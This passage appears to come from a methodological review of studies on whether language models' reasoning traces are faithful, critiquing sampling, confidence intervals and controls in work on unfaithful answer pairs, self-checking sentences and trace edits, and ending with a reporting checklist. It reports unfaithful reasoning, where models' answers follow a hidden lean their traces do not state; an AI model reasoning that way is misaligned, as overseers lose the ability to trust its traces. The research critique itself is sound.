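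Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain this. The two experiments may have used different wrong steps, since a language model wrote them at random. If so, the wording of the edit is another source of variation, which resampling continuations from a single wording would not reveal.

### A stable total with unstable parts

Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question from each of 15 models. They flagged a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that kind. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

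Using only five of the ten responses changed these shares by 0.4 percentage points on average and 1.2 at most, so an experimenter who needs only the total could have drawn half as many. For GPT-4o-mini, the share was 13.1% at temperature 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0.

The individual flags are less stable. With ten responses to each question, a model that guesses on both questions in a pair will show a gap of 50 points or more about 4% of the time, and half of those gaps will be in the direction the model leans. Arcuschin and colleagues worried that, with so many responses, some flags might arise by chance, so they sampled 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest shares of flagged pairs. On average, 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria. Other pairs can replace those that drop out, so a stable total doesn't show that the list of pairs is right. Likewise,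 a stable count of decisive steps in a trace doesn't show that the right steps were identified.

The 95% intervals in the paper come from resampling pairs of questions. But the pairs fall into groups of at most 100 that share a property and a comparison, such as which of two films came out later. A model's lean is shared across a group, and the per-group shares barely changed with temperature (correlation of at least 0.97). If results within a group correlate at even 0.05, then with groups of 100 pairs, the correct interval for a claim about comparative questions in general is about 2.4 times as wide as the one reported.

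The evidence for rankings at the bottom of the scale is weaker still. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two flagged pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro had seven, a difference that gives p ≈ 0.18 before adjusting for groups or for selecting the two lowest of 15 models.

### What the samples show about checks

Two of these studies provide evidence on whether a model's checks affect its answers. Bogdan and colleagues classify sentences such as "Let me verify" as self-checking. These sentences mostly came in the second half of a trace and had relatively little effect on the answer, although certain attention heads attended heavily to them.

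The low average is hard to interpret. Answers have usually begun to settle by the second half of a trace, so any sentence there is less able to change them. The average also mixes checks that pass with checks that find a mistake. If one check in 20 finds a mistake and moves the answer by 60 points, and the others have no effect, the average effect is 3 points. A study of checks should report the two kinds separately. It would also need many more problems than ten, because checks that find mistakes are probably rare.

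Effects on later text are easier to detect. In one trace, which counted digits on page numbers and ended in a wrong answer, a sentence proposing to check the hundreds place again raised the probability of a later checking sentence by 43 percentage points and the probability of the sentence stating the final answer by 41. If half the replacements passed the filter, the standard error is at most 9 points, and both effects would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 496 pairs among the 32 sentences in the plot. The paper also lists effects of 6 to 16 points in the same trace, many of which could be noise.

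von Recum and colleagues tested the opposite of deletion. They added the word "Wait" straight after each edit in the logic problems, to prompt the model to reconsider. After an unrelated topic at 10% of the trace, this raised the share of problems with at least five correct answers in eight by 20.5 points, averaged over the nine models. For the other six edits, the average change ranged from about zero to 3.2 points.

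The effect after an unrelated topic is far too large to be noise, but some of the smaller changes come from very few problems. For QwQ-32B with edits at 90% of the trace, the reported gain of 0.04 percentage points is one verdict out of 2,282. The experiment also needs a control that adds a neutral word such as "So" in the same place, to show whether "Wait" helps because it expresses doubt or because any word of the model's usual style brings it back to the problem.

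Neither study removed a check that the model ran in a tool. When a model checks its work in prose, it writes both the test and the result, whereas a script's output comes from outside the model and may contain something the model did not expect. Deleting a checking script could therefore have a larger effect than these results suggest.

The three studies that changed traces used open models, from 1.5 billion parameters up to DeepSeek-R1. Editing a trace requires being able to read all of it and make the model continue from the altered version, and companies often hide the raw reasoning of their leading models. Arcuschin and colleagues could include commercial models because they only had to ask questions, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. It is unknown how far any of these flip rates apply to the frontier models of 2026.

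### What a reader should find reported

- The edit itself, with examples, who or what wrote it, and how many versions the experimenter used
- How she chose the problems, traces and positions, including any requirement that the first answer was correct
- The number of problems, traces per problem and continuations per arm, counted after any filter or token limit
- The flip rate with no edit at the same positions, from fresh continuations at the same settings
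- The excess flip rate with a 95% interval that treats problems as the unit, or a statement that the claim covers only the problems tested
- The total number of comparisons and the correction for them
- The smallest effect the design could detect, above all when the paper reports that an edit made no difference
- The counts for each problem and arm, so that others can recompute all of this
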